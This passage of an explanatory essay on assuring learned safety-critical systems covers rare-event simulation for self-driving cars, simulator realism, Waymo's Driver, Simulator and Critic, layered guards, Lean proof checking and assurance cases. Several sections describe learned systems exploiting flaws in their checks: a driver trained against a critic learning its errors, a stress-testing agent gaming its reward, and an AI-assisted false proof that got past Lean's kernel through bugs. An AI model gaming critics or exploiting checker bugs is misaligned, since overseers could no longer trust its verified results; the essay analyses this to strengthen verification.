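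The estimate can go badly wrong if the generator rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose a mattress lying in the road also causes a crash on one trip in 100,000, but the generator mostly produces scenarios with cyclists and includes a mattress only once in ten million trips. The true crash rate is then 14 per million. In about 999 out of 1,000 test campaigns of 10,000 trips each, no mattress appears and the estimate stays near four per million. In the remaining campaign, a single crash with a weight of 100 pushes the estimate to 10,000 per million. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all campaigns is correct, but a developer who runs only one campaign will almost always get a figure that is too low.

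*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language model outputs, calls this problem under-coverage. Under-coverage can make an estimate collapse even when the test produces many more failures than normal use does.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used machine learning to choose the test distribution. They trained simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. To make learning possible, they discarded the time steps when no crash was near, which were 99.3% of the total in one experiment.

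On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.0000158% of 400-metre runs in ordinary traffic and in 0.321% of runs among the trained vehicles, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed within the precision of the test. Reaching the same precision took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and 91,000 among the trained vehicles, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of runs fell by a smaller factor than the crash rate rose because the weights varied, so some crashes affected the estimate much more than others.

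One training method that Feng and colleagues tried steadily increased the number of crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. They solved this by collecting training data with a policy that did not change as the vehicles learned. A developer should therefore check a learned test generator against ordinary simulation at least once, in a setting where crashes are common enough to count.

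### From a research model to a driving system

Importance sampling needs the real probability of each run, which comes from a traffic model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, point out that a model can reproduce ordinary driving well and still produce the wrong number of crashes, because its data contain so few. They gave each simulated driver a small probability of temporarily overlooking a neighbouring vehicle. They then adjusted the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of crashes resembled that in real records.

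The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This close match is partly due to the adjustment. The comparison also covers crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same researchers tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in this traffic. It drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. The weighted estimate was about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The system had also failed eight of 14 simpler tests with predefined situations, such as a pedestrian jaywalking.

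The laps also exposed a fault that predefined tests could easily miss. At a small roundabout, the car planned a new path around a vehicle that had edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, the car stopped at a green light because it predicted that a vehicle on the cross street would run a red light. The prediction software did not take traffic lights into account.

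The crash rate leaves out perception errors, a major source of danger. Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of all objects, so it could not miss a pedestrian or misjudge a distance. They acknowledge that sensor data and human behaviour over long periods remain difficult to simulate realistically.

### Measuring realism

If drivers in a city run red lights ten times as often as the traffic model predicts, each resulting crash in the test gets a tenth of the weight it should. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulator is, so developers need a way to measure realism.

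Evaluators can check a learned simulator by comparing its overall statistics with those of real behaviour. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic simulators, measures how probable recorded behaviour would be under the simulator. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), it does this with histograms of simulated behaviour, and reports the rates of collisions, traffic violations and driving off the road separately.

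Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, objects that similar statistics can have different causes. A simulated car might brake hard because it falsely detects pedestrians, while the real one brakes just as often because it mistakes tyre fragments for obstacles. Waabi, the self-driving company that Urtasun founded, therefore recreates individual real drives in its simulator, including the weather and the movements of other road users. It runs the same driving software in both and compares the paths:

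realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Waabi's simulator scored 99.7%, a figure that Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* repeated in February 2026. Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful. But the five drives she presents are all routine, such as changing lanes to take an exit, and the post does not state how many drives Waabi compared or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a 0.3% difference after one kilometre is 3 metres. An error of that size hardly matters in the direction of travel, but a sideways error of 3 metres is most of a lane's width.

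Waabi describes the 99.7% as an average, and an average can hide poor results in the cases that matter for safety. If a simulator scores 99.8% on 9,990 drives and 0% on ten others that are near-crashes, its average is still 99.7%.

Paired comparison is also hardest to do for dangerous events. Urtasun acknowledges that recreating them on real roads is ethically problematic and often impossible. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator that can generate tornadoes, floods and an encounter with an elephant, but its fleet has few or no real drives of this kind for comparison. Waymo told Axios that the simulator had the highest realism to date on internal benchmarks, but gave no figures.

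Missy Cummings told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models was "the ultimate in hubris". Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, raised the same problem, asking where the ground truth is when "you have AI talking to AI".

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated road users behave and move before crashes, and in how often different types of crash occur. Its simulator looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the scenarios it generates. But according to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), developers still lack standard ways to measure how realistic simulated rare events are and how many kinds a simulator covers.

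An unrealistic simulator does less harm when engineers use it to search for failures than when they use it to estimate a failure rate. Engineers can examine a simulated failure, try to reproduce it on a test track and discard it if it was an artefact of the simulator. Nobody investigates the millions of simulated runs that ended safely, so if one of them would have ended in a crash in reality, the error goes unnoticed and the estimated rate is too low.

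### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo said in December 2025 that it builds its machine-learning systems for driving, simulation and scoring (the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic) from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Its engineers adapt the network to each task. The resulting "teacher" models are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo uses each one to train a smaller "student".

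The Driver learns partly by reinforcement learning inside the Simulator, with feedback from the Critic. Waymo also uses the three to correct faults found on the road:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in records of real trips.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them.
3. The Simulator tests the new Driver, and the Critic verifies the fix.
4. Waymo releases the new version once its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk".

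Waymo's reasons for using a common base are partly practical. Developers used to build a separate network for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, and Waymo found that the resulting "modular spaghetti" became impossible to maintain at scale. Fewer, larger models make better use of its data and computing power, and the student models retain much of their performance. The Foundation Model also produces an explicit description of objects and roads, which the Simulator can use to create scenes efficiently and the Critic can check.

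In August 2026, Waymo added that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The Critic is a separate model from the Driver, but both are adapted from the same Foundation Model. If the Foundation Model represents a person lying in the road almost as it represents a rubbish bag, the Driver may pass too close, the Simulator may rarely generate people in that position, and the Critic may score the manoeuvre as normal. This would be a common-cause failure, with a high correlation between the Driver's errors and the Critic's. Waymo does not report that correlation in its posts.

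The overlap could be smaller than the models' common origin suggests. Each model is trained further for its own task. A Critic that analyses a complete record can also use later evidence, since a shape that is ambiguous at 60 metres may be obvious at five. Waymo also uses human judgement, reports from riders and communities, and several other evaluation methods. The Simulator may share less than the other two, because the world model that Waymo introduced in February 2026 builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Waymo has not explained how that world model relates to the Foundation Model.

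The Critic is therefore probably better at catching bad decisions about things the Foundation Model represents well than at catching gaps in the representation. Such a gap might have caused the construction-zone incidents of 2026, but people outside the company cannot tell without a published technical cause.

The onboard validation layer is meant to stop bad trajectories that this testing has failed to prevent. Waymo called the layer "separate" in December 2025, then described it as "independent" and AI-based in August 2026. Its techniques include reinforcement learning.

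Waymo's earlier post gives reason to doubt the layer's full independence. It lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the Foundation Model's outputs and presents the model's explicit description of objects as a basis for safety checks during driving. The Driver in the car has a similar structure. If the layer gets its list of objects from the Driver, it cannot protect anyone missing from that list.

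The posts do not state whether the layer has its own perception, whether its learned parts come from the Foundation Model, or what data Waymo used to train them. "Independent" could therefore mean anything from a separate program that uses the same perception output to a separate channel with its own sensors. The posts also do not give the rates at which the layer blocks trajectories or misses dangerous ones.

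### Training against a critic

A component that trains against a critic learns whatever raises the critic's score. Where the score is wrong, it learns the critic's errors.

A critic's accuracy before it is used to train a car is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards, because training pushes the car towards the responses the critic scores highest, including any it scores wrongly. Suppose a car can respond to a situation in 1,000 ways, and the critic gives 30 of them the top score. Twenty of these are excellent, and ten are unsafe in a way that the critic cannot detect. If it scores the other 970 correctly, its error rate across all possible responses is 1%. If the trained car then chooses at random among the 30, a third of its responses are unsafe, and the same critic's error rate on the car's actual behaviour is 33%.

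The stress-testing agent in Warner and colleagues' experiment exploited its reward in a similar way. It needed to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left to cause a collision, but it first added unnecessary errors to the right because these improved its score.

Scores for driving software also have flaws that training could exploit. According to *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), planners can match or exceed reported human scores on simulation benchmarks while rare, dangerous failures remain undetected. A score based on human ratings also did not consistently match human safety preferences. These findings do not show how far any particular planner has learned to exploit such flaws.

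Waymo's Critic supplies feedback during training and later verifies fixes. If the same version does both, a fix could pass because the Driver has learned one of the Critic's errors. Waymo does not state whether it separates the two roles.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping a second critic, preferably one that uses different evidence, out of training and using it sparingly. If engineers try 50 versions of the driving software and release the one that the second critic scores highest, they are selecting for that critic's errors too.

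People can also review a random sample of the top-scoring drives, not just the ones the critic flagged. In the invented example, where a third of the top-scoring responses are unsafe, a sample of ten would have a 98% chance of including at least one unsafe response. If only 1% were unsafe, reviewers would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Testing several companies' systems together

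These tools mostly test one developer's system in a simulated world. Liu and colleagues put a single automated car among simulated human drivers, and Warner and colleagues tested one lorry. Lee and colleagues simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also built a version of stress testing that looks for cases where a new collision-avoidance system fails and an older one does not. The two systems run in parallel simulators, so they never interact. Waymo's simulated traffic reacts to the Driver, but in its posts the company does not mention running a competitor's software.

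Stress testing works on compiled software, so two robotaxi companies could have their driving systems tested together without revealing their code. Each would give a copy of its system to a neutral tester. The companies would have to agree on who pays and what counts as a failure, and repeat the test whenever either one updates its software.

A company could instead train simulated versions of rivals' cars on recordings of the real ones its own cars have met. This needs nobody's permission, but the recordings would contain few dangerous encounters, and the model would become outdated when the rival changed its software.

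Testing more kinds of car would still miss failures that depend on how many cars are operating at once. Liu and colleagues leave congestion out of their assessment, although they mention reports that Cruise's robotaxis blocked junctions in San Francisco. A simulator would need to model hundreds of cars together, along with the remote staff who answer their requests, to reproduce the backlog in the 2025 blackout.

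## The last checker: where the chain ends and how much evidence it needs

Simulators, critics and monitors are often learned components themselves, so engineers need a reason to trust them too. This leads to a regress:

1. A learned component can fail in ways that nobody foresaw, so it needs a check.
2. The check is another learned component.
3. The check therefore needs its own check, and the chain never ends.

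Adding checkers does not remove the errors that all of them miss. Suppose a component makes 1,000 errors, every learned checker misses the same ten, and each catches 90% of the other errors that reach it. One checker leaves 109 errors, two leave about 20, and three leave about 11. No number of additional checkers would reduce the total below ten.

The argument fails if premise 2 is false at even one level. Engineers can end the chain with something simple enough to verify, or with measurements of actual outcomes. They can also let components check one another, which turns the chain into a circle.

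### Layered guards

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the first guard around a learned component may have to use machine learning. They propose guarding that guard with a simpler one, and so on, until the last one is conventional software that engineers can verify.

Nuclear power stations have a ladder of this kind, although all its software is conventional. A control system runs the plant efficiently. A limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within safe limits without stopping it. If the limitation system fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor, and the safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system is still useful because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

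In a car, the equivalents could be the main driving system, a second learned system used only for safety, and a conventional emergency brake. If a cardboard box is in the road, the second system may detect it as an unidentified object early enough for the car to change lanes, so the emergency brake is not needed.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways to arrange such guards:

| Guards around a learned driving system | Can engineers assure the whole? |
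|---|---|
| None | No |
| Conventional backup with its own simple picture of the world | Yes, for the hazards it can detect |
| Verified guard that uses the main system's world model | No, because an error in the model misleads both |
| The same guard, plus a conventional backup | Yes, and the backup acts less often |
| Guard with its own learned world model | No, because the guard's model may be the wrong one |
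| Guard and main system share a world model built by diverse perception systems | Only weakly |
| The same guard, plus a conventional backup | Yes, and the backup acts less often |

They argue that the learned guards need only modest assurance, because their only job is to keep the backup from acting too often. This is true only if the backup works almost every time. Suppose a dangerous situation arises 100 times a year, a learned guard handles 99 of them, and the backup brake fails on one demand in 1,000. The expected rate is one accident in 1,000 years. If the learned guard handles only 90, the rate is ten times higher. Engineers who don't want to rely on the learned guard have to assume that the brake faces all 100 situations.

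The main objection to ending the chain this way is that a simple guard covers few hazards. When the hazard is a pedestrian who may step off the kerb, the last checker is still a learned component.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, the last checker can be a small conventional program that checks every proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write proofs for a computer to check. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A proof term records every step of a proof, and the kernel checks that each step follows Lean's rules, whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

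In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to interpret such code. The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether it is the statement that anyone wanted. For example, someone might try to write Fermat's Last Theorem as:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

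This statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. In the terms used for other systems, the kernel verifies the proof, but people still have to validate that the code states the intended theorem.

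An expert can usually validate a short statement by reading it, but long ones are harder. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked all of those that define the "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

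Checking a theorem also doesn't guarantee that the written argument for it is sound. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a different, correct proof.

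They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but mathematicians who want to build on the paper's argument have to check the paper as well.

Software agents can use the same method, but only for requirements that someone can state formally. An agent could write a payment program together with a proof that no refund exceeds the price paid, and a kernel could check the proof. The agent could not prove that the program refunds the customers who deserve it, because nobody can state that requirement formally.

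### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel is also a program, so it can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because it exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) says that the developers released a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

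They also began to verify the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude wrote under heavy human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche is consistent, meaning it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. The official kernel then checked Claude's proof.

The official kernel is the program that had the bug, which makes this look circular, but a remaining bug would matter only if Claude's proof happened to depend on it. The result also relies on the consistency of set theory and on the software that compiles and runs con-leche. To reduce the risk from that software, the developers wrote another version in the programming language Rust and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

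*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The chain for that proof ends in a few assumptions about software, hardware and set theory, plus a human reading of the statement. Apart from the reading, every other proof in Lean relies on the same assumptions, so examining them helps justify trust in all of those proofs, whereas a learned monitor needs new evidence that it can be trusted for each new task.

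### How many hours a failure rate needs

When nobody can write the requirement down, developers can measure how often the system fails. If it fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, the probability of t hours without a failure is e^(−rt). This falls to 5% when rt = ln 20, or about 3. A team that observes 3/r hours without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below r. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 4.7/r hours in total for the same confidence.

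Catastrophic failures of airliners must be so rare that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of one type, or about one in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby give a figure of around 115,000 years, which is one billion hours. Without other information, that many failure-free hours give only about even odds that the next billion will also be free of failures. Even the shorter test would last more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

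American drivers have just over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to demand that driverless cars do far better, perhaps by a factor of 100 or 1,000. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought ten times better was "nowhere near good enough". The last column below uses Waymo's rate of about four million miles a week.

| Target | Fatal crashes per billion miles | Miles needed without one | Time needed |
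|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 10 | 300 million | 1.4 years |
| 10 times safer | 1 | 3 billion | 14 years |
| 100 times safer | 0.1 | 30 billion | 144 years |
| 1,000 times safer | 0.01 | 300 billion | 1,440 years |

Lower standards are much easier to test. If a judge rejects all of 3,000 invalid refunds, its developer can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Bloomfield and Rushby think testing may be enough for applications that need only modest confidence.

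*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives two conditions for such tests. Cases must appear with the same probabilities as in real operation, and the method of deciding whether each result is correct must be sound. A crash is usually obvious, but someone has to decide whether a refund was valid. People could judge 3,000 refunds themselves, but not three billion. If a language model judges them, the measurement depends on another learned checker, which must also be checked.

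### Prior confidence and staged deployment

Engineers can justify a low failure rate with much less testing if they already have good reason to think the system has no dangerous faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with test results. It is conservative because it assumes the least favourable failure rate if the system does have a fault.

Let p be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system has no dangerous faults. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would get through n hours of testing without failing. At a constant failure rate, it would get through those hours and the next 10n with probability x¹¹. Once a system has passed the first n hours, the probability that it also passes the next 10n is

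(p + (1 − p)x¹¹) / (p + (1 − p)x).

The engineers don't know x, so they use the value that makes this probability lowest:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Worst-case probability of 10n more hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 0% | No guarantee |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that n failure-free hours make another 10n likely if engineers begin with 95% confidence that the system has no faults. The test adds little to the assurance from the earlier analysis, since a system with a 95% chance of having no faults already has at least a 95% chance of never failing.

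Staged deployment, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping, applies this tenfold multiplier repeatedly. A new system might need assurance for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few copies are in use. That takes 10,000 hours of testing. If no failure occurs that year, those 100,000 hours support a second stage of a million hours. At the same rate, the fifth stage reaches a billion hours.

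Learned components may not qualify for either method. Prior confidence comes from a nearly complete understanding of the system, which nobody has for a large neural network. Bensalem and colleagues add that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that nobody can believe a model is perfect. If a team has seen its pedestrian detector miss someone, its confidence that the detector has no faults is zero, and the last row of the table applies. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that careful selection of training data and redundant components might justify some prior confidence in less critical applications.

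Updates also weaken the evidence, because a new version of a model may fail where the old one did not. If a company drives four million miles a week and releases new driving software every six weeks, each version covers 24 million miles. Even without a fatal crash, that mileage would show only that the version's fatal crash rate is below 125 per billion miles, about 12 times the human rate.

Experience with earlier versions is still some evidence, but the company needs to justify how much weight it gives that experience. If each release had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that 20 releases introduced none would be about 82%.

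### What 270 million driverless miles can support

Waymo has the largest body of such evidence on robotaxis. Sataua reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

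With that many events, chance is not a plausible explanation. Loupia cautions that the result depends on the method, and the hardest part is estimating what human drivers would have done on the same roads. But even if Waymo's estimate for human drivers were double the true rate, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

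The evidence about injuries also remains fairly useful despite software updates. In the example of a new version every six weeks, human drivers would have about 91 injury crashes in 24 million miles, and a version that matched Waymo's average would have about 16. A dangerous new version would therefore soon stand out, although only after it had injured people.

Fatal crashes are too rare to support such a conclusion. Even if there had been none in the 271 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be about 11 per billion miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports an even larger advantage for serious crashes, but that figure is based on fewer events than the one for all injuries.

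An average can also hide differences between places and conditions. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the IIHS result. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas before it paused freeway rides in November. Miles driven on city streets provide little evidence of how the cars handle a construction closure on a freeway.

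A count of injury crashes would omit the closures that Waymo's cars entered, because Waymo reported no injuries or collisions there. It would also omit most of the delays caused by stopped cars in the San Francisco blackout. The mileage also cannot show how a fleet ten times larger than the ones that drove those miles would behave when many cars send requests for help at once.

Finally, the mileage measures the whole service, not its parts. If the main driving software seldom plans a dangerous path, the cars could have an excellent record even if the onboard checker hardly works. To assess the checker, engineers need to know how often the software planned a dangerous path and how many of those paths the checker blocked.

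### When components check one another

A second component's approval is informative only if that component is less likely to approve wrong outputs than right ones. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and a judge accepts 99% of the right ones.

| Wrong outputs that the judge accepts | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 5% |

In the last case, the judge's approval adds no evidence. Adding judges that miss the same errors would not change this, which is why Kohli's panel of nine was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

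A component can also seem to confirm its own mistakes. Some perception systems use a model of the world to predict what the sensors will detect next, and correct the model when the prediction is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such a system with a blind spot for white lorries against clouds. The sensors miss the lorry, so the model doesn't include it and predicts that the sensors will continue to detect none. The predictions match the sensor readings, so the system doesn't correct the model before the car hits the lorry. Different sensors could detect the lorry and reveal the mistake.

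The false proof about the Collatz conjecture shows how much a checker's origin matters. Lean has several alternative kernels. One, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code. Another, nanoda, is an independent program that did not have that bug, but a week-old version accepted the false proof because of a different bug. An AI tool from OpenAI later found more bugs in the official kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them.

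Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical about independent checkers and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught the additional bugs. But an AI tool had found those bugs by searching the kernel for faults, so this is not evidence that a second checker has ever caught an error in ordinary use.

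The false proof also exploited both bugs at once. Two rare bugs seldom affect the same proof by accident, but a model searching for a proof that both checkers accept might combine them. De Moura says Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Developers who train agents against several checkers should still not treat the checkers' measured error rates as fixed, because training rewards any output that gets past all of them.

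### The possibly perfect channel

Two channels rarely fail independently, so engineers usually can't multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply two other probabilities instead. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that it has no design faults.

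Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is not perfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
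3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect as a whole, whatever the demand. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one demand does not change the probability that B is imperfect, so the two probabilities multiply.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

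If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. Engineers could support the figure for A with about 30,000 failure-free test demands, and the figure for B with proofs and analysis. Testing the complete system to the same standard would take about three million demands.

Step 4 would not work with B's failure rate, because a fallible B is more likely to fail on the hard demands on which A fails. A perfect B would not fail on those demands either.

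The bound assumes that the two channels have no common cause of failure, such as a mistake in the safety requirements that both of them implement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the assessors' doubts about such causes:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for C. British guidance for civil nuclear plants sets the same limit on what assessors can claim about common-cause faults. With this value, the bound in the example rises from 1 to 11 per million demands. C accounts for 10 of the 11, so making B's proof more convincing would hardly lower the bound.

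A formally proven channel may still be imperfect because its specification may be wrong, so evidence that people have validated the requirements matters as much as the proof.

A learned monitor cannot normally be the second channel. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a single observed failure disproves a claim of perfection. A monitor that catches 95% of bad actions in a test is therefore certainly imperfect, so p_B = 1 and the bound is p_A, the same as without the monitor. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but to take credit for that, engineers have to measure how often it fails on the demands on which A fails. An exception might be a network small enough for engineers to verify on every possible input.

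A learned system can be channel A, however, because A needs only a measured failure rate. For example, A could be the driving software and B a conventional emergency brake. The bound then applies only to hazards that the brake is designed to handle. Suppose the software fails in one in 10,000 dangerous situations, whether or not the brake covers them, and the brake covers 30%. Among a million dangerous situations, the brake then covers 300,000. With 99% confidence that the brake is perfect, the bound allows 0.3 failures in these, leaving aside common causes. The software would still fail in about 70 of the other 700,000. The total falls only from 100 failures to about 70, so widening the brake's coverage would help far more than raising confidence in its perfection to 99.9%.

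## Who assures the whole: assurance cases, standards and divided responsibility

A proof for the brake, a failure rate for the driving software and a mileage record for the fleet each support a different claim. Someone has to combine them before deciding whether the service is safe enough to run. Developers usually do this with an assurance case, which starts from one claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The American standard UL 4600 applies this approach to driverless vehicles. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the case has to show that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

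### A worked assurance case

A hypothetical robotaxi service has three layers. Learned software drives the car, a learned monitor checks each planned path, and a conventional emergency system stops the car when the monitor raises an alarm. The top claim in the service's assurance case is that the current version, driving on one city's streets in dry weather, causes at most 10 dangerous events (crashes and near-crashes) per 100,000 hours.

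| Subclaim | Allowance per 100,000 hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Component: the software rarely plans a dangerous path | 100 dangerous paths | Weighted simulation, compared with road records |
| Monitor: it misses at most 5% of those paths | 5 missed paths | Tests on dangerous paths that this software has planned |
| Response: the car stops safely after 99% of correct alarms | About 1 failed stop | Analysis of stopping distances; track tests |
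| Interaction: few dangerous events arise while every layer works as specified | 4 events | Joint simulation, hazard analysis, other operators' incident records |

Let D be the number of dangerous paths, m the share that the monitor misses, r the share of stops that fail, and I the number of events from interactions. The total is

D × (m + (1 − m) × r) + I = 100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) + 4 = 9.95.

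The response claim is the easiest to support, because engineers can state exactly what a safe stop is. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls such a requirement an "actionable specification". An autopilot that must stay inside a geofence has one, but a classifier that must recognise Persian cats does not. The monitor claim has no such specification, so it must be supported with statistical evidence.

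The interaction claim covers events such as two fleets blocking each other, or a lorry running into a car that stopped for a false alarm. Its figure of 4 is what remains after subtracting the figures for the other claims, and nobody could measure it by testing one car.

A reviewer with little time should concentrate on the monitor's 5%, which can be wrong in three ways.

It holds only where the monitor works. Suppose low sun blinds the monitor's camera during 10% of driving hours, and dangerous paths are as common then as at other times. Ten of the 100 dangerous paths go unchecked, the monitor misses 4.5 of the other 90, and the total rises from about 10 events to about 19.

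The figure also depends on which errors the engineers used to test the monitor. If they used artificial ones, such as paths aimed straight at a parked van, the monitor may do much worse on the driving software's own mistakes, because the monitor and the software may overlook the same objects. At a miss rate of 20%, the total is about 25.

Updates are harder to notice. Suppose engineers retrain the driving software on the paths that the monitor blocked, and this removes half of those errors, so the software now plans 52.5 dangerous paths instead of 100. With the old 5% miss rate, the assurance case predicts about 7 events. But the software still plans the five dangerous paths that the monitor missed, because nobody knew to train on them. The true miss rate is now 9.5% and the true total is about 9.5 events, so the assurance case shows a large improvement in a service that has barely improved.

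Developers cannot avoid this problem by freezing the software. According to the National Academies, any system that works in an open environment needs a continuous loop of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining. The monitor's miss rate must therefore be measured again each time either component is retrained.

### Whether a learned part can count towards safety

A component receives safety credit if assessors let the safety argument rely on it. Road-vehicle standards are fairly open to giving learned monitors this credit. Under UL 4600, whose third edition added driverless lorries in March 2023, a learned monitor can receive credit if the evidence supports the claim made for it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that the older road standards cover hardware and software failures and functional deficiencies, which is not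 enough for highly automated cars.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production vehicles. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it offers little help with learned simulators and critics.

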